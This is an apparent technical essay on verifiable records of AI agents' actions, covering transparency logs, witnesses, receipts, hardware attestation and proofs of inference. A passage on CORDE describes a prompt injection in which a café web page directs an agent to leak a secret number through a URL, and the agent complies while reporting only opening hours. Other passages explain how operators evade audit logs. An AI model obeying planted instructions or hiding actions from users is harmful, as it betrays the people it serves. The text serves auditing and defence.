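The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. The auditor combines the first two and checks that they give the saved root₆, then combines all three and checks that they give the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, h₁₋₄ would have changed too. The old value of h₁₋₄ would then fail the second check, and the changed value would fail the first. For a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

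An auditor can detect a rewrite of the log only if they saved its root before the rewrite. Someone who first looks at the log in December can't tell from the log alone whether the operator rewrote it in November.

### Two readers who never compare notes

A dishonest log operator can show different trees to different readers, which is called a split view, without breaking any of these proofs. For example, entry 6 could be the real payments record in the tree shown to the bank and a harmless substitute in the tree shown to the auditor. Both readers receive signed checkpoints, and every inclusion and consistency proof they request succeeds. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view defeats their auditing methods, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

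The bank and the auditor can expose the split by comparing checkpoints. If both have a checkpoint for eight entries and the roots differ, the operator has signed two contradictory statements, and anyone can verify the signatures. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, an early draft of a log for AI agents' identities, tells monitors to treat such a pair as evidence of misconduct. If the checkpoints are for different sizes, the bank and the auditor can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't produce. The operator can't merge the two trees later, so it has to maintain both for as long as the bank and the auditor keep returning.

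An auditor and a bank may not know of each other, so witnesses compare the log's checkpoints for them. Sigsum, a transparency-log project, builds witnesses into the log's design instead of leaving readers to exchange checkpoints.

Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log sends each new checkpoint to a witness, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the witness signed. The witness checks the log's signature and the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the witness checks that the root is the same as before. It then saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature. The witness must check and save in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave it with the older checkpoint saved, and the log could then rewrite the entries added between the two checkpoints.

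A witness needs little storage or computing power because it stores only one checkpoint per log and never reads the entries. For the same reason, its signature is not evidence that the entries are true or that none are missing.

Under *tlog cosignature*, the companion specification for these signatures, a reader can require a minimum number of witnesses before accepting an inclusion proof. How many dishonest witnesses this tolerates is a matter of counting. Suppose all readers use the same list of N witnesses and require t signatures. An operator with two trees needs t signatures on each. The f dishonest witnesses will sign both, but each honest witness will sign only one, so the operator needs 2(t − f) honest signatures from the N − f honest witnesses. A split view is therefore impossible if

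2t > N + f.

With five witnesses, a split view takes one dishonest witness if t = 3 and three if t = 4. But with t = 4, the log can't issue an acceptable checkpoint whenever two witnesses are offline.

If enough witnesses collude with the operator, each reader gets a checkpoint with all the required signatures, and the readers again can't detect the split without comparing checkpoints. The formula also assumes that the readers share a list of witnesses. If the auditor and the bank rely on entirely different sets of witnesses, the operator can show each set a different tree, even if every witness is honest.

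The witness protocol also doesn't yet specify how the people who monitor a log should obtain checkpoints, and it acknowledges that a log could give them an outdated view. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures and refusing a checkpoint whose newest signature is, for example, a month old.

### What a receipt promises

In June 2026 the IETF published the architecture by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues as RFC 9943. The RFC standardises how to register signed statements in a log. Its examples concern software supply chains, but a statement can contain anything, including a record of an AI run.

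The issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt is an inclusion proof with the service's signature. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines its format. The sample receipt in RFC 9943 is for the last of eight entries in a tree and contains three hashes. Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt offline, even years later. The TRACE payments record has only the address of a registry entry, so the auditor has to look up the entry and rely on whatever the registry returns at the time.

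A receipt shows that the statement was in a tree with a particular root when the service signed, but not that other readers see the same tree. RFC 9943 requires every service to keep its log append-only and show everyone the same sequence, but that isn't evidence that a given service has complied. A receipt has to contain an inclusion proof, while consistency proofs are optional.

RFC 9943 also allows an exception to the append-only rule. If someone steals the key that signs receipts, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. This is sensible after a real theft, but a dishonest service could falsely claim a theft to remove entries. An auditor with a receipt from the removed part could at least ask for an explanation.

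The mandatory checks establish who signed the statement. Any further checks depend on the service's registration policy, which may admit every authenticated submission. For payments records, a useful policy would require the chip's quote, check that its field d commits to the key that signed the record, and reject records from a gateway running in software mode. Without such rules, a record made without a TEE can get a valid receipt.

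The service must register the policy itself in the log and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. Auditors can therefore find out which rules applied on the day of a payment, which they can't do with the verifier's policy in the TRACE example.

In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, issuers can submit only a hash when a statement is large or sensitive. This protects the customer's data, but the service then can't apply rules to the hashed content. They also warn that statements may not appear in the log in the order they were issued, unless the policy guarantees it. Issuers can register some statements and withhold others, so relying parties should refuse any statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

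### Why a missing record may leave no gap

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts this architecture to AI agents, with the aim of making omissions detectable. (SCITT is the IETF's name for the architecture.) Every consequential action, such as a payment, has to produce exactly one record. The company signs the record and gives it the next number in that agent's sequence, starting from zero. It also chains the records:

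cₙ = H(H(recordₙ) ‖ cₙ₋₁ ‖ timeₙ ‖ agent's identifier).

A reader checks the record's hash, signature and place in the chain, and confirms that its number is one more than the previous record's.

An independent custodian, which must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, holds the chain and issues receipts. It rejects any record that doesn't follow from the last one or that arrives more than 300 seconds after the company's software captured it. According to Emirdag, the guarantees are void if the company and the custodian are the same organisation, and the two could falsify the evidence by colluding.

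In Hood's draft, by contrast, the platform that issues an agent's identity runs the log, and only that platform may submit entries. Hood argues that this stops an agent from forging its own audit trail. That is true, but an auditor usually suspects the company rather than the agent, and here the company would keep the log. Hood leaves witnesses to a later version. One step also looks impossible, because the log entry for a new agent must contain the agent's identity document, and that document must contain the receipt for the entry.

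Emirdag's custodian improves on a log the company keeps, because once the company has submitted records 0 to 4, it can't remove record 3 without the custodian's help. But the sequence numbers don't reveal payments that were never recorded, because they count records rather than payments. Suppose the agent makes a payment that never reaches the recording software. The next payment that does reach it becomes record 5 and links correctly to record 4, so the chain has no gap.

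Emirdag writes that a gap in the record numbers is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the recording software. This holds only if the software numbered the record before the attacker suppressed it. The draft also lets the custodian number records as they arrive, in which case a record that never arrives leaves no gap.

The company can also hide the final record from the auditor. If it withholds record 4, the auditor receives records 0 to 3, which form a complete and valid chain. Nothing in record 3 shows that another record followed.

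The company could also give a second agent a new identifier. Each agent has its own chain, so nothing in the first agent's chain refers to the second. If the company never registers the second chain, the auditor has no reason to look for it.

Honest companies have the same problem. Khare describes it in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, drawing on experience with AgentTrace, an open-source tool for recording coding agents. The recorder may start after the session begins, the agent may launch a program that the recorder doesn't observe, or a network request may bypass the logging proxy. AgentTrace can chain its entries with hashes, but an intact chain only shows that nobody changed what the tool captured. Khare therefore wants every report to state what the recorder couldn't observe, next to the events it recorded.

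*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) is a later draft than Emirdag's and more cautious. It says that a receipt doesn't show that the recording was complete or that nothing happened outside it, and it forbids implementers from implying otherwise. I think this is the right position for a format, since software can't record an event it never received, whatever the format.

Neither draft is an established standard. The IETF lists Emirdag's as an individual submission with no formal standing. Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October 2026, and Toraman's expires on 25 December.

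The auditor can check for missing payments most simply without the log, by asking the bank for a list of payments from the company's account and matching it with the records. If the bank lists four payments and there are only three records, a record is missing, whatever the hashes show. This works because the bank keeps its own list. There may be no independent list of the emails an agent sends or the files it deletes.

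### Recording an action before it happens

A log is easier to keep complete if the system can't act until it has made a record. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called CORDE, which protects people who give private data to an AI agent. The data stays inside a TEE unless the system first records exactly what it will send out, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read.

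Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider would like to see users' data but won't do anything that users could detect, because that would damage its business. They also assume that the TEE hardware works, and they exclude side channels.

The agent runs in one TEE and the log in another. In the agent's software, user data has a type that the program can't send outside. The log must confirm that it has stored the record before the program gets a version of the data that it can send, and the program can send that version only once.

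The ledger numbers each user's records from 1. To read them, the user sends a nonce, and the ledger signs a reply containing the nonce and the latest number n. The user then checks that they have received every record from 1 to n. The provider can't withhold the final record without being detected, because it can't produce a fresh signed reply with a lower n.

CORDE prevents a split view without relying on witnesses. The ledger generates its own key pair inside its TEE, and the public key identifies the log. Before sending any data, the user checks that the agent's TEE is tied to that key, and later checks that the records they retrieve come from a ledger with the same key, so the provider can't write to one log and show the user another. The ledger also holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to approved software tied to the same log, so the provider can't reopen an old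 conversation in a system that writes to a different log.

In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a reference number to keep secret, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to put the number in a web address and open that address. The agent obeyed, but its answer gave only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user's log contained the full address, including the number.

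Recording with CORDE increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Shiina and colleagues measured this by running 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify, once with CORDE and once without. The agent completed 96 tasks in each run, a low success rate that they attribute to the model and its setup. Running the model took most of the time, so the relative delay might be larger for a faster agent. The ledger could store about 880 records per second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

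To test completeness, they compared the ledger with the requests the outside servers received. All 13,402 requests matched ledger records one to one. They also made the ledger fail on purpose and confirmed that the agent's requests didn't go out. They describe these tests as evidence that the system works as designed, not as a security proof.

The design would suit the payments agent, but two of its assumptions don't hold there. CORDE's user controls the secret and gives it only to a TEE they have checked. The payments company controls its own bank login, so it could make a payment from an ordinary laptop and leave no record. To prevent this, the bank would have to accept only instructions signed with a key that the gateway's quote commits to.

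The payments company may also be less worried about detection. If someone deletes records from CORDE's storage, the user gets an error instead of an incomplete list. Shiina and colleagues concede that users may be unable to tell this from an accidental loss. The provider they assume would avoid such errors to protect its reputation, but a company hiding a fraudulent payment might blame a crash. In the current design, a crash can indeed make the old log unreadable if it destroys enough copies of the ledger's protected state.

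### A log inside a TEE

Running the log in a TEE removes the need for witnesses, but the first five premises, from the secrecy of the chip's key to the link between measurement and output, must then hold for the log as well.

CORDE's test system ran both the agent and the ledger on AMD SEV-SNP machines in Microsoft's cloud. If a flaw like Mior affected those machines, an attacker could falsify both a record and the log that should expose the change. Running the agent and the ledger on different manufacturers' chips would reduce this risk, though the interposer attacks have affected both Intel and AMD.

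Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator can't roll back the ledger by restoring an earlier copy of its state inside the TEE. Current server processors don't check that memory holds the latest value written to it, and DDRop exploits this. Nobody has reported using DDRop on a ledger, but in principle someone with physical access could use it to make a ledger lose its newest records and still sign its replies. CORDE's ledger runs as three copies that have to agree, which would make this harder, but one operator may control all three machines.

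Unlike a TEE, witnesses don't depend on any chip, but readers have to find independent organisations to run them. Witnesses and a TEE work well together, because an attacker would have to defeat the hardware and also persuade enough witnesses to collude. A few outside witnesses seem worth having for the payments log even if it runs in a TEE, since each has to store little.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

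A log that is append-only, consistent and complete still exposes nothing if nobody reads it. The longest-running evidence comes from website certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates in other organisations' names. In response, Certificate Transparency had certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs, where the owner of a web address can search for any they didn't request. Many browsers reject a certificate unless they get proof that at least two logs have it.

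As Laurie and colleagues stress, the logs don't prevent a wrongly issued certificate. They let the people affected find it.

Public logging can go wrong, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) shows. Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at 1.1.1.1 to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in public logs, and Fina said they were for internal testing.

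Cloudflare didn't notice the certificates for more than eighteen months. Someone posted about one on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled reports to its security programme on 2 September and early on 3 September, and began to investigate only after someone wrote to a public mailing list later that day. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next day. One of them had been valid since 24 May.

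Cloudflare was unusually well placed to catch this, since it runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about unexpected certificates. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also received too many alerts about its own domains to review by hand, so it hadn't turned them on for every domain.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service. Apart from Microsoft's products, major browsers and phones didn't trust Fina by default, which limited the danger. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". It depended on Fina having logged the certificates. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require proof of logging, so unlogged certificates would still have worked for clients that trusted Fina.

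Monitoring a log of AI records would be harder than Cloudflare's task of finding certificates that contained its own address. An auditor of the payments agent has to detect false records that look like true ones, and missing records that the auditor cannot find by searching the log. Many of the entries contain only hashes, so an outsider can learn almost nothing about the payments from reading them.

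Making the entries readable would create a confidentiality problem. Emirdag wants access to agents' records restricted, and notes that even the times and sequence numbers reveal how busy an agent is. But restricting access means fewer people can watch the log. The most likely watchers are parties who already have the details, such as the bank, which could check each record that concerns one of its accounts. Someone still has to pay for that work and decide who responds to an alert.

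Certificate Transparency got certificate authorities to publish their certificates because browsers reject those without proof of logging. A log of AI records needs similar enforcement. If banks, customers or regulators accept unlogged records, the company has little reason to log the embarrassing ones.

### The effect on the record

A record can still be authentic and accurate if the log fails, even if the log's operator was dishonest. The auditor doesn't need the log to check the chip's signature, compare the measurement with the reference value or confirm that the output matches.

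However, the auditor can no longer be sure that the bank has the same records, or that those records include every payment. If an approved-software list depends on the same log, the auditor also cannot be sure that every customer received the same release.

A trustworthy log also protects against backdating. If the company makes a record in December and claims that it existed in June, the record will be missing from every checkpoint that readers saved before December. But if the operator can rewrite the log and nobody saved a checkpoint, readers have only the operator's word for an entry's date. This matters most after a chip's key leaks, when an auditor needs to know which records are older than the leak.

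Some of this is recoverable if other people kept copies. A checkpoint the bank saved in June, with witnesses' signatures, still commits to everything that was in the log then. A receipt from June is also evidence against a service that later denies having the record. If a payment never reached the log, no saved checkpoint can recover it, and the auditor has to check the bank's own list.

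## Which records survive when an assumption fails

If the public log is dishonest, an auditor can still rely on the payments record they are examining. If someone has stolen the chip's key, that record is worthless as evidence, even if the log is honest. The table shows what happens when each of the six premises fails and the other five hold. "Lost" means the record no longer supports the property. "Weakened" means the record supports it only in part, or only with outside evidence such as a bank's list of payments.

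| Premise that fails | Authenticity | Accuracy | Freshness | Completeness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chip's key is secret | Lost | Lost | Weakened | Weakened | Intact |
| 2. The chip reports truthfully | Intact | Lost | Weakened | Weakened | Intact |
| 3. The machine is in trustworthy hands | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Intact |
| 4. The reference values are right and the verifier is honest | Intact | Lost | Weakened | Weakened | Intact |
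| 5. The measurement covers the system and is tied to its output | Intact | Lost | Weakened | Weakened | Intact |
| 6. The log is sound | Intact | Intact | Weakened | Lost | Lost |

The third row contains no "lost" because a hostile person with access to the machine would cause most damage by stealing the key or falsifying the measurement, and the row covers only cases where neither has happened. In those cases, the auditor loses only a reason to believe that the key is still secret and the measurement is accurate.

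The nonce sets the earliest date a record could have been made and the log sets the latest, so one failed assumption does not remove all evidence of freshness. A thief with the chip's key can answer any nonce, which removes the earliest date but leaves the latest. If the log is dishonest, the latest date is lost and the earliest remains.

Completeness is weaker in every row because an unapproved gateway can leave calls out of its records. Consistency depends only on the log, unless the log itself runs in a TEE, as CORDE's does. In that case, a single chip flaw could damage all five properties.

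### Why a later check can't repair an earlier failure

A quote forged with a stolen key passes every later check, because each check works correctly on false input, and a sound log then preserves the false record.

Sound hardware can't reveal a missing record, because the chip doesn't count payments that bypassed the gateway. Better chips therefore do little to make the set of records complete, and adding witnesses doesn't make the records more accurate.

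An auditor who doubts a record's content should check the chip and the machine first, because the later checks are uninformative if either has failed. If the auditor suspects a missing payment, they can start with the bank's list, which doesn't depend on the company's hardware.

### Sorting 10,000 records after a key leak

The figures in this example are invented. The payments company runs 40 machines, and each makes 250 records over twelve months, 125 in each half of the year, for a total of 10,000. The company then learns that one machine's key has leaked, and investigators establish that the leak happened no earlier than the end of month six. The number of records in doubt depends on what the verifiers checked and whether a sound log establishes the records' dates.

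| | Sound log | No log |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers tie each record to a known machine | 10,000 × 1/40 × 6/12 = 125 | 10,000 × 1/40 = 250 |
| Verifiers accept any genuine chip | 10,000 × 6/12 = 5,000 | 10,000 |

The leaked key can only sign records as its own machine. If the auditor knows which machine signed each record, the 9,750 records from the other 39 machines are safe. The log shows that half of the remaining 250 are also safe, because a record logged in month four, for example, must have existed before the leak. Without a log, the thief could backdate a November record to March, so all 250 are in doubt.

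The second row assumes that the verifiers checked only that the chip was valid and kept only their verdicts. Any record could then have come from the leaked key. If someone kept the quotes, the auditor can usually find the chip's identifier, and the first row applies instead. AMD's VLEK is an exception because it hides the identifier.

Late logging increases the number of records in doubt. If the company logs each record a month after making it, the machine's records from month six don't reach the log until month seven, and the number in doubt rises from 125 to about 146. If nobody can say when the key leaked, the log can't show which records predate the leak, and 250 records remain in doubt even when the machines are known.

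Tying records to machines helps only if the machines don't share secrets. If all 40 gateways signed records with the same key, a thief who got it from one could forge records from any of them. Some real systems share secrets this way. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received its consensus seed.

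A record in doubt may still be true. The auditor can compare the 125 records with the bank's list. A match confirms that the payment happened, but not which model or policy approved it.

### When failures combine

The conclusion needs all six premises. If each holds with a probability of 99% and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94.

These probabilities are also invented, and I know of no good estimates of the real ones. The weakest premise matters most. If one premise has only a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold falls to about 86%, and making the other five certain would raise it only to 90%. A company that owns its servers and is itself under audit should therefore worry about custody before it spends more on witnesses.

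The premises aren't independent. If one company makes the chip, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, a court order or a dishonest manager could undermine the first, second and fourth premises together. This needn't lower the 94% probability that all six hold. If those three premises always hold or fail together, there are in effect only four separate risks, and that probability rises to 0.99⁴, or about 96%. However the six failures are linked, it can't fall below 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 94% or rise above 99%.

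Using one company for everything removes the cross-checks, though, because its documents can all agree even if they are all wrong. With separate suppliers, a false verdict may conflict with another supplier's reference values, which gives the auditor something to investigate.

Shared causes do the most harm when someone adds a second check as a backup. Suppose two verifiers each wrongly approve 1% of bad records. If their errors are independent, both approve the same bad record 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each verifier's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty list, the figure is about

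0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.11%,

which is eleven times as high. Before paying for a second verifier, an auditor should find out where it gets its reference values.

### Using two chip makers

The payments company could run its gateway on both an AMD and an Intel machine, and the auditor would accept a decision only if the two records match. The second machine would have to check the first one's decision without acting on it, so that the company doesn't pay every invoice twice.

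Keeping one record on an AMD server and another on an Intel server would help against a flaw such as Mior, which affects AMD's secure processor, and against a dishonest employee at one manufacturer. It would help much less against the company running the AI system, because interposers work on both makes, and someone who can open the AMD server can probably open the Intel server beside it. Both servers would also run the same gateway, so a backdoor in its source code would affect both records.

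### Having a second operator re-run the model

A second operator can check the model's answer by running the same request on their own copy of the model and comparing the results. This check does not rely on the first operator's chip, but the auditor has to trust the second operator or rerun the request themselves.

Random sampling and rounding make it difficult to reproduce a model's output exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable word. A major cause is that servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

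*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how much removing this effect slows a server. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 1,000 identical answers from a smaller model but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, then reduced the loss to about 34%. Both sides still need the same type of GPU and the same software.

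The method of Karvonen and colleagues tolerates small differences instead. The model gives each possible next token i, a word or part of a word, a score ℓᵢ. The sampling program adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise. When the verifier's calculation picks token a but the operator reported token b, the verifier computes

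δ = (ℓₐ + T·gₐ) − (ℓ_b + T·g_b).

A small δ suggests that two tokens were nearly tied and a rounding difference changed which one was chosen. A large δ is hard to explain if the operator ran the model honestly. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. It adds no overhead for the operator, and the verifier can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the operator generated it.

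This method is better at catching a company that has used a cheaper model for months than one that altered a single payment. An approval may depend on one word, and a single token usually provides too little evidence for a reliable decision. The operator also must not choose the seed, or it could try different seeds until the model approves the payment.

The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model as well as the prompt and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models have none of these. An auditor with legal powers might get them, but would then need to confirm that the company handed over the right weights.

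A system that checks answers by re-running the model can still depend on hardware assumptions if it must protect the customer's data. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which an operator publishes encrypted requests and answers, and anyone may challenge an answer during a fixed period. After a challenge, a committee re-runs the model and compares the outputs byte for byte. The re-runs take place inside TEEs, because only an attested TEE can obtain the key to the customer's data. The system therefore still relies on the hardware assumptions, but spreads them over several machines. It also assumes that verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the money pledged as security are honest. An auditor who asks in December about a June payment may find that the challenge period has ended.

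### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in any chip. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them much as a hash does. The operator then writes the model's calculation as equations over whole numbers and proves that it has values that satisfy them all.

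*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a checker can verify a calculation without repeating it. Much of a model's work is adding up products of numbers. A method called sumcheck can check a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge, and the prover's answer reduces the claim to a sum with half as many terms. A prover with a false total is almost certain to fail one of the rounds. Published systems compute the challenges from hashes instead of using a live checker, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

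Until recently, these proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues reported that a system by Chen and colleagues needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove about 110 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes another system from November 2026 that proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds.

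| System | Model | Hardware for the proof | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Not given | 2,646 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU server | About 0.68 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Not given | 51 |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.009 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 |

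The systems differ in what they prove and at what security level, so the table shows only the scale of the change. Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference program, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary software processing the same text.

Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. If each of the 10,000 records in the invented example involved one request of that length, proving them all would cost $640. The proofs would take up about 1.3 TiB, at 134.8 MiB each. An agent may make many requests per payment, but the limits on what the proofs cover now seem a bigger obstacle to a payments audit than cost.

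FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Sable's most probable next token agreed with the original model's at 86.3% of positions. An operator who wants proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number version to customers. This looks feasible, because Solberg's program for doing so was as fast as a common 8-bit version when serving one request at a time, and generated text at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32. The program also gives exactly repeatable answers, which would make re-running much easier.

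FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which is probably too few for a payments agent with long instructions. It doesn't check random sampling either. Sable handles longer contexts and sampling, but its proofs reveal some information about the calculation. About 19,000 of them would expose the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

Song's design, which covers closed models running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, commits to the whole calculation but proves only randomly chosen pieces. If a share σ of the work is bad and the checker samples k pieces, the cheating goes undetected with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. At the default setting, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the work is bad or half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule, so it does not cover an operator who changes one word of an approval.

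In a small test reported in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving five of 45 candidate steps took 22% of the resources needed to prove everything, and had an 11% chance of including any given bad step. One such check would probably miss a single fraud, but if an operator cheats at one step in every run, 50 independent checks would catch the cheating with a probability of about 99.7%.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation. It takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. However, the method assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces. This is an empirical claim, and it could turn out to be false for two similar models.

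With a full proof, the argument about the model's answer no longer needs the first three premises. The proof also settles much of the fifth, because it covers the weights and ties them to the output. The fourth premise remains, since someone still has to confirm that the published commitment belongs to the model the company promised to use. The log is still needed to find missing records.

For the payments agent, the proof would show that the model produced the words "approve invoice 17" from a given prompt. It wouldn't show that the prompt contained the real invoice or that the gateway made the payment. Song adds that such a proof shows the provider has a valid calculation, but not which GPU carried it out. A government that wants to know what a particular data centre ran would still need evidence from the machines there.

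According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. I think this is the best early use for these proofs, because an auditor could confirm that customers are getting the model that outside evaluators tested.

### Different evidence for different parts of an agent

An agent's model and tools may need different kinds of evidence. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), for combining them. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and states how to check each one. A hash of the document is the agent's identifier, so the operator can't replace a strong check with a weak one without changing the identifier.

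Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined evidence is sound against an attacker only if the evidence for every component is. If a TEE attests to one tool and a committee attests to another, someone who can defeat either can falsify part of the trace. A developer can mix kinds of evidence to suit each component, but one kind doesn't protect the components that rely on another.

When the agent reaches a model over the internet, VET uses a web proof. An independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection, so the agent's operator can't change the reply undetected. The notary can't read the reply, but it then signs a commitment to the conversation. In the payments example, a web proof could show that Anthropic's server sent the reply. This seems to be better evidence for the record's model entry than a hash of weights that the gateway never had, but the auditor would still have to trust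 that Anthropic ran the model it named.

In tests with five commercial models, the first message took 16% to 77% longer with a web proof than without one. By the 32nd message, replies took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, because the notary had to process a growing conversation. Relaying messages through a TEE added at most 18%, but the secrecy of their contents then depended on the TEE.

Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that used the TEE relay for public market data and web proofs for the model. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when the TEE relay handled both. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

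VET aims to make evidence independent of the host, but the host can still delay outputs or choose which ones to show. It can also replay an old proof, because the current design doesn't guarantee freshness. Anyone who steals the notary's signing key can forge conversations. For this part of the agent, VET relies on the secrecy of a notary's key instead of a chip's. The developer could split the notary's role among several organisations, which isn't possible with a chip's key.

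### Keeping records for years

AMD's certificates for individual chips last seven years, and an auditor may need to check a record after that. The signature will still match, but the auditor has to know whether the chip made it before the certificate expired or someone else made it later with a stolen key. A log entry made at the time of signing can settle this if the key was still secret then. The auditor also needs saved copies of the certificates and revocation lists, because certificate authorities commonly drop expired certificates from their revocation lists.

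A large enough quantum computer would cause a broader failure. AMD and Intel sign quotes with elliptic-curve cryptography, and such a computer could calculate a private key from the public key in a certificate. The first premise would then fail simultaneously for every chip that signs this way, including chips that no longer exist. In the invented example, all 10,000 records would be in doubt unless other evidence showed that they existed before anyone could forge them. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist. New chips with quantum-resistant signatures will protect only new records.

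Hash functions resist known quantum attacks much better than the signatures on old records do, so record-keepers can use them to protect those records. While the old signatures are still secure, a record-keeper gathers the records, quotes, certificates and reference values and puts them in a Merkle tree. Several independent organisations then sign the tree's root with a quantum-resistant method and keep copies. A later reader can recompute the root and confirm that the files existed by the date it was signed. The organisations have to repeat the process before the new signatures become weak. The process can't make an already doubtful record more reliable.

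Proofs of inference can become less secure over time in similar ways. Xia and colleagues describe proofs built from hashes as plausibly safe against quantum computers, but many of the smallest proofs use elliptic curves. *NanoZK* (2026) produces proofs of under 4 KB for each part of a model's layer, and their security depends on a problem that a quantum computer could solve. Sable uses hashes, which is one reason its proofs are large.

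Re-running depends on old equipment as well as old files. EigenAI's exact comparison requires the original GPU type and driver version, so an auditor in 2036 might have to find a working H100. Verifying Sable's proofs requires only the checking program, which takes less than a minute on one core of an ordinary processor.
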